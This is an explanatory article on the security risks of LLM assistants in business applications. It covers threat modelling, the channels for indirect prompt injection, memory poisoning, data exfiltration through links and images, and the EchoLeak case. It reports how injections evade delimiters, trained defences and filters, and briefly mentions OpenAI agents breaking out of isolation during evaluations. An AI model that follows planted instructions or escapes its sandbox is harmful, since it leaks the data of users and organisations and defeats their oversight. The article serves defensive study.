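# Security risks of adding a language model to an application, including the aggregation of sensitive data

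## How an application changes when it calls a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Companies build LLMs into applications so that people can use ordinary language to ask for tasks such as finding a clause in a contract, summarising a week of email, or drafting and sending a reply. This changes the application's security because text it reads can work as an instruction, text it produces can carry data out, and the model acts with somebody's permissions. To make the assistant useful, the company often also has to connect records that it used to keep in separate systems. This is called aggregation, and it makes the combined data more valuable or revealing than its parts.

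### Threat modelling

Engineers look for such weaknesses through threat modelling, studying a description of a system to find where its security or privacy could fail. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces the method to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough.

The method uses four terms. An asset is anything of value that needs protection; Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* counts customer trust as one, alongside card numbers and passwords. An entry point is a place where data or requests come in. An attacker is a person with a goal and a particular level of access, so someone who can only email the company is a different attacker from someone with a staff login. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system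 that deserve different levels of trust.

A data-flow diagram shows components as boxes, data flows as arrows and, by convention, trust boundaries as dashed red lines. Reviewers look most closely at the arrows that cross a trust boundary, where the receiving side often has to check who is making the request and whether they are allowed what they ask for, and may have to treat the incoming data as untrusted.

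### The example before the model

An imaginary company of 2,000 people keeps its email, HR records and customer contracts in three systems, each with its own login. HR staff can open every personnel record, other employees can open only their own, and the sales and legal teams can open contracts. Programmers wrote the queries in advance, so when an employee looks up her holiday balance, the HR page runs a fixed query for that one field, using the employee number from her login. If the programmers did this correctly, nothing she types can turn it into a query about a colleague's salary. Anyone can send text to the company's mailboxes, but the mail server only stores and forwards it, and a person decides what to do about it.

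The data-flow diagram shows almost no connections between the three systems. Someone who wants to compare a salary with a customer contract needs two logins and has to copy the data by hand.

The company now adds a staff assistant, a single chat box that reads email, HR records and contracts and can send email. This removes some trust boundaries and leaves others in place. Microsoft (2026), writing about its own secure-development practice, is therefore a little imprecise in describing AI systems as collapsing the clear trust boundaries of conventional software. Following one request shows which boundaries remain.

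### One request, step by step

An account manager asks the assistant when a customer's contract comes up for renewal and tells it to send the customer's buyer a reminder. Ordinary code receives the request and checks her login, as before. This code, which developers often call the orchestration layer, runs the whole cycle and calls the model as one component.

The orchestration layer first looks for material relevant to the request. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model will read. Many systems search by meaning. A separate program turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the text, and a vector store holds the embeddings, usually with the text they came from. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using AI systems, describes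 how the retriever converts the request into an embedding too, finds the stored passages with the nearest embeddings, and appends their text. The retriever selects passages only by nearness unless developers add another test. A search about renewal terms may return the contract, an email thread about the contract, and an HR memo on renewing somebody's employment. The application reaches the live mailbox through a connector, which gives it standing access to another service.

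Next the code assembles the context window, which is all the text the model gets for one response. It usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the user. The code also adds the account manager's request, the retrieved passages, the earlier turns of the conversation and a description of each available tool. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the result as one flat sequence in which the developer's instructions and text from outside sit side by side. Headings and labels can mark where each piece begins, but they are also just text in that sequence.

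The model then returns text, which may be an answer or a proposal to use a tool. A tool is a function that the application lets the model call, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. A proposal to send an email names the tool and gives the recipient, subject and body. The model cannot send the email itself. Other components carry out the call, as *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (2026) points out. In the design that *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes, the orchestration layer may check, change, block or run each proposal. Whether it does more than run them depends on the code the developers wrote.

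Suppose the model proposes a look-up in the contract repository. The code runs it and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues from the longer text and may propose the email next. A language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to reach a goal is called an agent. According to *ToolMinimize* (2026), one request may set off 5 to 20 tool calls. Each call passes data to a tool that another organisation may operate under its own data policies. Some agents also have a memory, which *MemLineage* (2026) describes as a lasting store that the host program or the agent writes to and that later requests draw on.

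The application keeps a log throughout. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends recording enough to spot an attack, potentially the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds the identifiers of retrieved documents, user approvals and the model version. Investigators will want all of this, but recording it means that a question about a renewal date leaves contract terms and correspondence in a log that none of the three old systems had.

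The layout is common. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes an assistant for health records with much the same parts, including a model that may run on a third party's machines.

| | Three separate systems | With the staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Login pages and form fields; incoming email, which people read | The same, plus the chat box and any email, contract, HR document, tool result or saved memory that reaches the context window |
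| Exits | Screens for the logged-in user; email that a person writes | The same, plus the model's answers, email that the model drafts and the application sends, and the values in every other tool call |
| Permissions | Each person's own, system by system | The same, plus the assistant's standing access to all three systems through its connectors |
| Stores | Mail server, HR database, contract repository | The same, plus the vector store, conversation history, any memory, and logs of prompts and answers |
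| Outside parties | The suppliers of the three systems | The same, plus the model provider and the operators of connectors, tools, vector store and logging service |

Everything in the left-hand column still applies. The permissions row is a particular concern because an agent typically has the same access to every tool whether or not the task needs it, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). The HR connector was open even though the account manager's question had nothing to do with HR.

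### Which boundaries code still enforces

Code still checks the login and sets the list of tools. It can limit the search to documents that the account manager may open, if the developers build that in, and it can refuse to send an email to an address outside an approved list. These checks give the same result however anyone words a request.

Other boundaries now depend on what the model does with its context window. The model determines whether a sentence in a customer's email counts as information or as an order, and whether an HR passage that the search happened to return appears in the answer. It also determines whether any rule that exists only in the system prompt, such as an instruction never to discuss salaries, is followed. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) explains that classical systems keep instructions and data in separate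 channels, while an agent's context mixes them. Nothing in that context marks a document as data only. David C attributes this to the way the models work, since they have no separate internal categories for data and instructions and only predict the next token.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-information assistant with a tool that fetches web addresses, and deliberately did not check which addresses the tool would accept. This left it open to server-side request forgery, a known weakness in which an outsider gets a server to request an internal page that the outsider cannot reach. With a plain system prompt, typing such requests into the chat worked at least some of the time against five of seven models. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all forty trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in none.

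The researchers then listed the permitted addresses in the system prompt and told the assistant to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attempt on every model. When the hostile instruction was in a stored audience review that the assistant read while answering an innocent question, the results varied by model. With the added rules, Llama 3.3 fetched the forbidden page in all ten trials, up from six without them, while GPT-oss 120B fetched it in none, down from five. The other five models never fetched the page, with or without the rules.

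The experiment was small. The ten trials ran one after another in a single conversation, and the researchers did not tune their wording against the stronger models. Even if the trials had been independent, ten failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. Still, the same application with the same rule was safe or highly vulnerable depending on the model behind it, and companies change models often. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian most emphasize a remedy in code, in which the model names an event and the application builds the address itself.

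*Thinking about the security of AI systems* (Martin R, 2023), another NCSC post, already suggested putting a rules-based layer outside the model to stop damaging actions whatever the prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues more generally that a system should treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats a program, and check every action at the point where it would take effect. The researchers acknowledge that the rules are hard to write for an assistant, because its task changes with each sentence the user types. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. A rule that lets an assistant email customers does not stop it from sending a customer the wrong email.

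### Attackers, and failures without one

When an assistant can search employees' email, an outsider's message can enter the model's context window if it matches an employee's question, whereas previously the outsider needed a person to act on the message. Text that makes a model act against the developer's or user's intent is called prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, and its author doesn't need to be a user of the assistant.

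A curious employee with a login can ask the assistant about a colleague's pay without any technical skill. If the assistant searches with broader permissions than his, it becomes a confused deputy, a program induced to use its permissions for someone who lacks them.

If the company rents its assistant, another tenant (another customer organisation on the same service) is a potential attacker, because the supplier's software handles both customers' data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's five classes of attacker do not include other tenants, so a company that rents its assistant should add them.

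A compromised supplier can do more. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario similar to the running example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent took every action. An insider at a supplier may not need an exploit. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list staff with privileged access to logs, prompts and data stores as a separate type of attacker. The controls they propose are mostly organisational: separation of duties, approval steps and audit.

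Some failures involve no attacker. The assistant may attach the wrong customer's contract, or pick the wrong one of two people with the same surname. In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft asks teams to plan for such accidents and for users who accept wrong answers too readily. It also argues against discounting a severe failure because it is rare. Even in an organisation of 2,000 employees who each make twenty requests a day, a one-in-a-million error would occur about once every 25 working days. Models also do not always stay within the limits of their task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, broke out of isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check on the action itself works the same way whether an attacker, an error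 or the model's own objective causes it.

### What carries over from web security

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared the ten main LLM risks published by OWASP, a community project on application security, with the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software flaws. They found counterparts for all of the risks except misinformation. Sensitive information disclosure corresponds to the catalogue's entry on exposing data to unauthorised people, and excessive agency, where a model can do more than it should, corresponds to missing authorisation. The researchers based the matches on their own judgement of structural similarity, so a fix for a catalogued flaw may not work for the matching LLM risk.

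Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian come at the question from the other side. They take eight old web vulnerabilities and trace how an attacker could reach each one through a model. For five they found documented cases; the other three they constructed by analogy. The model, they conclude, usually does not create the flaw. It carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts what the model produced. The familiar repairs therefore still apply at that component:

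- If a web page displays the model's answer as live code, an attacker's script can run in the reader's browser. The application should encode the answer before display, as it would any stranger's text.
- If the model can name any record, a user may reach somebody else's. The application should look up records only within the user's own entitlements.
- If the model writes whole database queries, the usual defence of inserting user values into a fixed query no longer suffices, because the query is not fixed. The database account should be read-only and limited to named tables.

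Developers cannot count on a complete fix for prompt injection like the one they have for SQL injection. SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, is nearly thirty years old, and David C says attacks peaked around 2010. It is now rare on websites because parameterised queries keep the command and the data apart, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A context window has no such separation, and David C thinks it may never have one. He says an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

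## New ways for attackers to put text in front of the model

A parameterised query protects a database because the database determines what the command will do before it processes the user's text. In a careless version of the HR page that shows an employee's holiday balance, the program pastes the employee number into the query and sends the result as one string. The database relies on punctuation to tell where the value ends and the command resumes, so a value containing the right punctuation can add its own command. In the parameterised version, the program sends a query with an empty slot for the number. The database parses the query, which fixes what it will do, and only then puts the value in the slot. The database then only compares whatever the user typed with the employee numbers in its table.

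A language model has no parsing step that separates instructions from data, so any text in the context window can change its output. Developers can put markers around a retrieved document, and the model's maker can train it to ignore instructions inside them. But the model learns only a tendency, which holds for some wordings and fails for others, whereas a database uses a fixed rule to separate instructions from data.

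David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives the candidate's instruction in the same input as the recruiter's. The candidate needs no access to the system beyond being able to apply for the job.

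The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, adapting it from SQL injection. In most early cases, users typed instructions to override the developer's. In 2023 *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive through content such as emails and web pages.

### Ten input channels

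For the staff assistant, the channels differ in who can write to them and in how long the text stays there.

| Channel | Who can write to it | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Anyone with a login | The conversation, or longer if the application keeps a history |
| Emails | Anyone who knows an address | Until someone deletes the message |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often visitors who post there | Until somebody changes the page |
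| Shared documents | Employees, customers and suppliers who can edit or submit files | As long as the file, and any copy in the vector store |
| Images and audio | Whoever sends or uploads the file | As long as the email or document that carries it |
| Tool results | The tool's operator, and anyone who can write to the records it reads | Usually one task, though the record behind it may last for years |
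| Tool descriptions | The tool's operator | Every request while the tool stays connected |
| Skill files | The author, and anyone who can alter the file | Every task that uses the skill, until someone removes it |
| Link parameters | Whoever makes the link | One conversation for each click |
| Saved memory | The assistant, after reading any of the above | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it |

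An employee who types a hostile instruction into the chat usually gains nothing beyond his own access, unless the assistant has more access than he does. But employees also paste in text they have not read closely, such as a customer's long complaint, and may pass along a hostile instruction that the customer wrote.

Email requires no login at all, and a message can sit in the mailbox for months until an employee's question brings it up.

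The owner of a web page can change it after the company has checked it, or serve different text to software than to people. Strangers can often add text to the page too. In the concert assistant that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested, the hostile text was in an audience review. Shared documents can contain text that people don't see, as the CV did. A vector store may keep the old version of a passage after someone has corrected the original file.

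Attackers can put instructions in images and recordings because a model that accepts these converts them into the same kind of input as text. A filter that examines only text will miss those instructions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by an application-security vendor, describes this route as increasingly practical and mostly undefended.

Tool results can look more trustworthy than they are. A company owns its customer database, but a customer may have typed the name, address and notes in it. Tool descriptions are a different problem because the application puts them in the context window even if the model never uses the tool. The operator of a calendar tool can therefore influence the model's answer to a question about contracts, and may be able to change the description after the company has approved the tool.

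A skill file is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job, such as making presentations. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) note in *SKILL-INJECT* that skills typically come from outside developers through public marketplaces, and that users rarely examine them in depth. A malicious instruction is harder to notice in a skill file than in a customer's email, because the whole file consists of instructions.

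Some assistants accept requests through link parameters, the parts of a web address that pass information to a page, so that a link opens the chat with a question already filled in. An attacker can write the question in such a link, and the assistant receives it as if the employee who clicked had written it. Developers can reduce this risk by displaying the text and waiting for the employee to send it.

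Attackers can use text from any other channel to plant a lasting note in an assistant's saved memory, which researchers call memory poisoning. Suppose the assistant summarises a supplier's email, and text in the email causes it to save a note that this supplier's invoices need no second check. Weeks later, when the email is no longer in the context window, an employee asks about an unpaid invoice, and the application adds the note to the context as an established fact. Nothing in the note shows that it came from the supplier, and it remains even if someone deletes the email. If all employees share one memory, the note also reaches people who never received the email. Developers can make the application record the source of every note and ask the employee before saving anything from an outside source.

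### Success rates in tests

Schmotz and colleagues tested attacks through skill files. They added harmful instructions to 23 skills for work such as document processing and payments, then gave coding agents ordinary tasks that called for those skills. The test covered 202 pairs of tasks and instructions. Some instructions were plainly destructive, such as deleting every file. Whether others were harmful depended on context. For example, sending a copy of each edited file to an outside server is a backup if the company approved the server, but otherwise it is theft.

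In single runs, the agents carried out between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the plainly harmful instructions. They carried out 41% to 79% of the context-dependent ones, but those figures are hard to interpret because no rule forbade the action. When the researchers added a policy against the action to the system prompt, the average rate across three models fell from 46.8% to 26.1%. Under the same policy, the rate was 43.7% when the attacker also wrote a sentence of the skill's short description, which the agent loads before it sees any task. Moving the harmful part into a script also helped the attacker, often because the agent ran the script without checking it.

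These models date from late 2025, and developers have since published better figures for newer ones. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes figures from the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Adaptive attacks on the model in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In October OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports them as 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, the more important figure for a company whose assistant reads customers' email.

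The numbers come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. They also depend heavily on who is attacking. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that withstood all 720 runs of a commissioned test. A researcher's targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, is built on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

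### Why a low rate can still be too high

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Indirect injection succeeded in 2.87% of attempts against GPT-6 Sol. At that rate, ten attempts give the attacker a 25% chance of at least one success, 24 give about 50%, and 100 give about 95%, and sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing. At the model's 0.01% rate for direct injection, a hundred attempts would give only a 1% chance.

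Repeated attempts at an attack are often not independent, because a model that ignores a message once will probably ignore the same message again. According to figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight. The measured rate was 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts.

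Skill-Inject provides similar evidence. GPT-5.2 carried out 18.3% of the plainly harmful instructions in single runs. If attempts were independent, 64% would succeed at least once in five tries. When Schmotz and colleagues placed each instruction at five different positions in the file, 38.9% succeeded at least once. The comparison is rough because the 18.3% and 38.9% figures come from different subsets and different automated graders.

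An attacker who changes the wording can also do better than the formula predicts. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, built a small laboratory in which an agent held a dummy secret and read a web page designed to extract it. They worded one attack on GPT-4o, an older model, in five ways. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and averaged 52%. At that average, the formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts that three attempts would succeed 89% of the time. An attacker who tried three different versions would succeed about 96% of the time, because he would not repeat a version that does not work.

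Finding the first working version was much harder. Thirteen pages that Rahman and Kim wrote around new ideas failed in all 130 trials. No attack succeeded in the 48 valid trials against the ChatGPT product, as opposed to the bare model. But when they kept the structure of a successful page and changed one field, the best variant worked 60% of the time. One attacker's discovery can therefore be easy for others to reuse.

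David C expects attackers to need some practice, and suggests that companies watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. This works only if the attacker practises on the company's own assistant. Someone who rents the same model can practise where the company can't see, then send a single email once the attack works.

### Marking, training and filters

Developers have tried to make the model itself, or a second model beside it, resist injection, but they often test these defences against a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. In the automated attacks, a program proposed wordings, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the scores to produce better ones. The study also included an online competition with more than 500 participants. Adaptive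 attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Marking is the easiest of these methods to apply, and developers can do it without changing the model. The application puts delimiters around part of the context, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, to help the model tell whose task it is doing. David C says this does make injection harder. Nasr and colleagues tested one method of each kind, Spotlighting (delimiters) and Prompt Sandwiching (repetition). Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their own search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both methods. The successful texts often presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required, and emphasising the task does not help against such texts. Marking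 also does not help with skill files, because the model is supposed to follow their contents.

Developers can also write a rule into the system prompt, but its effect depends on the exact wording. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, a ban on revealing the secret "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. The leak rate was 48.8% with a version that listed specific behaviours but omitted the general phrase.

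Training goes further because it changes the model itself. Developers train the model to give the system prompt more weight than the user, and the user more weight than a retrieved document. Meta SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in sections marked as data. In a standard set of agent tasks, 2% of known attacks and 96% of adaptive attacks got past it. Many of the attacks that defeated trained models imitated text from a higher-ranked source. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Those models became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks against them during training, and then only to attacks of that kind.

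Ranking also conflicts with ordinary use. An employee may ask the assistant to follow the checklist in a colleague's email, which a model that refused every instruction in an email could not do. The model has to judge which instructions the employee wants it to follow, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

Filters check what goes into or comes out of the model without changing the model itself, and the application withholds anything they flag. The weakest kind is a list of forbidden phrases because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. Trained classifiers did somewhat better, but Nasr and colleagues still got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The successful texts often resembled routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate mail.

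MELON, a more elaborate detector, runs the model a second time, asking for a summary in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as prompted by the document. Attacks against MELON succeeded 76% of the time on one model, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

Filters work better against attackers who have not adapted to them. Rahman and Kim tried a detector that flagged every variant of their main attack with no false alarms, but they had designed those variants to mislead the agent, not the detector. Schmotz and colleagues asked models to screen skills before installation. The models approved 88 to 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the harmful ones, but many still rejected a skill when company policy expressly allowed what it did.

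Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could fail at all, however much effort the attack took, so their figures do not predict how many attacks would succeed at a real company. They gave the attacker ample computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score, which an outside attacker would not normally see. The competitors had less information but still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting. All three methods are worth having against crude attacks, but none is strong enough to be the only protection for HR records when the model also reads customers' email.

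### How often it happens

OWASP published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes it as a guide to the most critical risks, developed by hundreds of specialists. Earlier editions relied entirely on specialists' judgement. For this one, according to the software-security company ReversingLabs, the project leaders also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found 6,639 detailed enough to sort. The specialists' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, so that a single unusual year cannot overturn the specialists' view.

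| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text that makes the model act against the developer's or user's intent |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching someone not entitled to it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | A model with more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, tools or other components |
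| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with the data that shapes a model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that run up costs or exhaust a service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that people or programs rely on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Disclosure of the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in storing and searching embeddings |
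| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Programs that trust a model's output without checking it |

Prompt injection would not be in the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. The alternative explanation is that specialists overrate the risk.

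A low count could mean that defences were stopping many attacks or that few people were attacking. OWASP's results give some reason to doubt the first explanation. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incidents, so effort alone does not keep a risk out of the incident record. The first explanation also requires defences that work, and Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve that they tested. Defences could still explain the low count if real attackers have been less persistent than researchers, or if limits on what the model could do stopped the attacks that got past its other defences.

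Some of the gap may come from how incidents are recorded. A vulnerability database lists product flaws, not victims. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that, as Cross notes, allowed data theft without any action by the user, can be one entry however many companies used Copilot. A company that loses data through an assistant it built itself may have nothing to submit to such a database, and may not notice the loss. An injection may also be classified as disclosure, which is its result, if it is reported only as an assistant leaking a file.

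There are also reasons to discount the vote. The voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incidents, so specialists can misjudge what goes wrong most often. Some also earn their living from defence. Steve Wilson, who co-led the list and told ReversingLabs that injection is now as unavoidable as death and taxes, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). However, he recommends measures that do not depend on buying an injection filter: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own identity, a policy check outside the model, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

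First place is too high if the ranking measures harm recorded so far, but it is easier to defend as a judgement about where the technology is going. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, and that agents with memory and access to files had become the norm by 2026. Incidents involving the older applications are weak evidence about the risks of an assistant that reads outsiders' email, can open HR records and can send messages itself.

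## How data leaves through the model's output

An outsider who gets an instruction into the staff assistant's context window still has to get the data back. He has no login and can't see the assistant's answers, so he needs a program that handles the model's output in a way that sends the data to him.

There are plenty of candidates, because several programs handle a model's output. The chat page turns it into headings, links and pictures. The orchestration layer runs parts of it as tool calls, and other programs may save it to a file or execute it as code. If a customer's email shaped the output, each of those programs is in effect receiving untrusted text from the customer. Developers easily miss this because the text arrives from a component they built themselves. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email.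 According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), the product passed output to another component without neutralising characters that had a special meaning there. (A CVE number identifies one publicly recorded vulnerability.)

### The exits

Sometimes the application shows text to the wrong person without any injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor typed, without checking whose order it was. The numbers were predictable and attempts were unlimited, so a visitor could collect other customers' email addresses and delivery details one after another.

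Links can leak data because the browser sends the text after the site's name in a web address to the site's server, which normally logs it. For example, the model might write a link to an attacker's site, labelled "renewal form", with a colleague's salary in the address. If an account manager clicked the link, the attacker would receive the salary.

An image can send data out without a click, because a browser requests the picture as soon as it finds the image's address in a page. The request delivers any data in the address, even if no picture comes back.

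Any tool that contacts an outside service can leak data, not just obvious risks like email, because the call sends the service the values that the model filled in. A web-search query, for example, can send a clause from a confidential contract to another company's servers, yet developers may class the search tool as read-only and harmless because it changes nothing in their own company's systems.

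If the assistant saves a report containing an image or link, the request that leaks the data may go out days later, when somebody opens the file or a program generates a preview of it. The person who opens the file may never have used the assistant.

Output that another program executes can do more damage, because the code runs with that program's permissions and can reach data that was never in the context window. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian collect cases for three kinds of program:

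- **Browser.** A researcher got the chat page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to run a script that its model had produced. The script could read the token that kept the user logged in. If an application stores such output in a ticket or report, the script can also run for everyone who opens it later.
- **Database.** A chatbot wrote its own queries and used a database account with access to every table. It could turn a plain-language request for all the user records into a valid command, so the visitor needed no knowledge of SQL.
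- **Terminal.** A tool for managing Amazon cloud accounts passed the model's text to the operating system's command line. Instructions in a project file could make the model add a second command, which the tool then ran (CVE-2025-5277).

### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an outsider could steal data through an assistant. Its three conditions are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In a post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) expects the same kind of theft wherever a system combines all three.

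The staff assistant meets all three conditions. Suppose a customer's buyer writes to the account manager and hides in his message an instruction telling the assistant to find other customers' discounts and email them to him. When the account manager later asks the assistant about his renewal, the search returns the message and the model follows the instruction.

The company could give the assistant access to only this buyer's contract and correspondence, which he already has. Even if the model then followed the instruction, it would have no other customers' contracts to send.

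If the assistant never read untrusted content, the instruction would not reach the model. Disconnecting the mailbox would stop this message, but customers also write parts of the contracts and fill in fields of the customer database, so the company would have to exclude or clean those too.

If the assistant could not send data out, the model might still list the discounts in its answer, but only the account manager would see them, and she can already open those contracts. Removing the email tool alone would not stop data from leaving, because loading an image in the answer could also send the discounts to the buyer.

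Removing any one of the three conditions stops an outsider from stealing data this way. It doesn't stop an outsider's message from making the assistant give a wrong renewal date, or a curious employee from reading a colleague's salary in an answer. The conditions don't have to occur in the same conversation, because an instruction planted in the assistant's saved memory can take effect in a later conversation, when the HR records are open.

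### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The group published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had dealt with the flaw (SiliconANGLE, *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open the attacker's email or click on anything.

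The attack combined features that each had an ordinary purpose. Employees receive email from strangers, and Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mailbox and OneDrive files and the company's SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Copilot's chat page displays images, and Teams has a service that fetches web content for users. An attacker sent an employee an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search returned that email. The model followed the email's instructions to pick out sensitive information and put it in an image address. The browser requested the image through the Teams service, which passed the information to the attacker's server.

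Microsoft had protections at several points along this route, and Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), the researchers' own report, explains how each failed. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but it missed the email, which was worded as instructions to its human recipient. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. The chat page also had a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load images, which included Teams, though not the attacker's server. Copilot normally cites the documents it has used, which might have alerted the employee, but the attacker had included an instruction not to mention the email.

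The attacker could reach anything in the context window, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. He could not control the timing, because the attack began only when the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve his email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that mentioned many common workplace subjects.

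Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted input leads the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that the narrower name is useful because a precise description makes a precise defence possible. Programmers, for example, developed a specific protection against stack overflows only after distinguishing them from other memory errors. The comparison is only partly fair, because a stack overflow overwrites a known location in memory that a program can check, while nobody can check a model's context window in that way to see which sentence prompted an answer.

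Willison reported on 11 June that Microsoft had rolled out its fix. Ravia does not say what Microsoft changed. The fix stopped the researchers' attack, but Copilot still read outside email alongside private files, and its answers could still contain images. The list of permitted image servers that Ravia published also included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which an attack the following year used to send data out.

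### SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak

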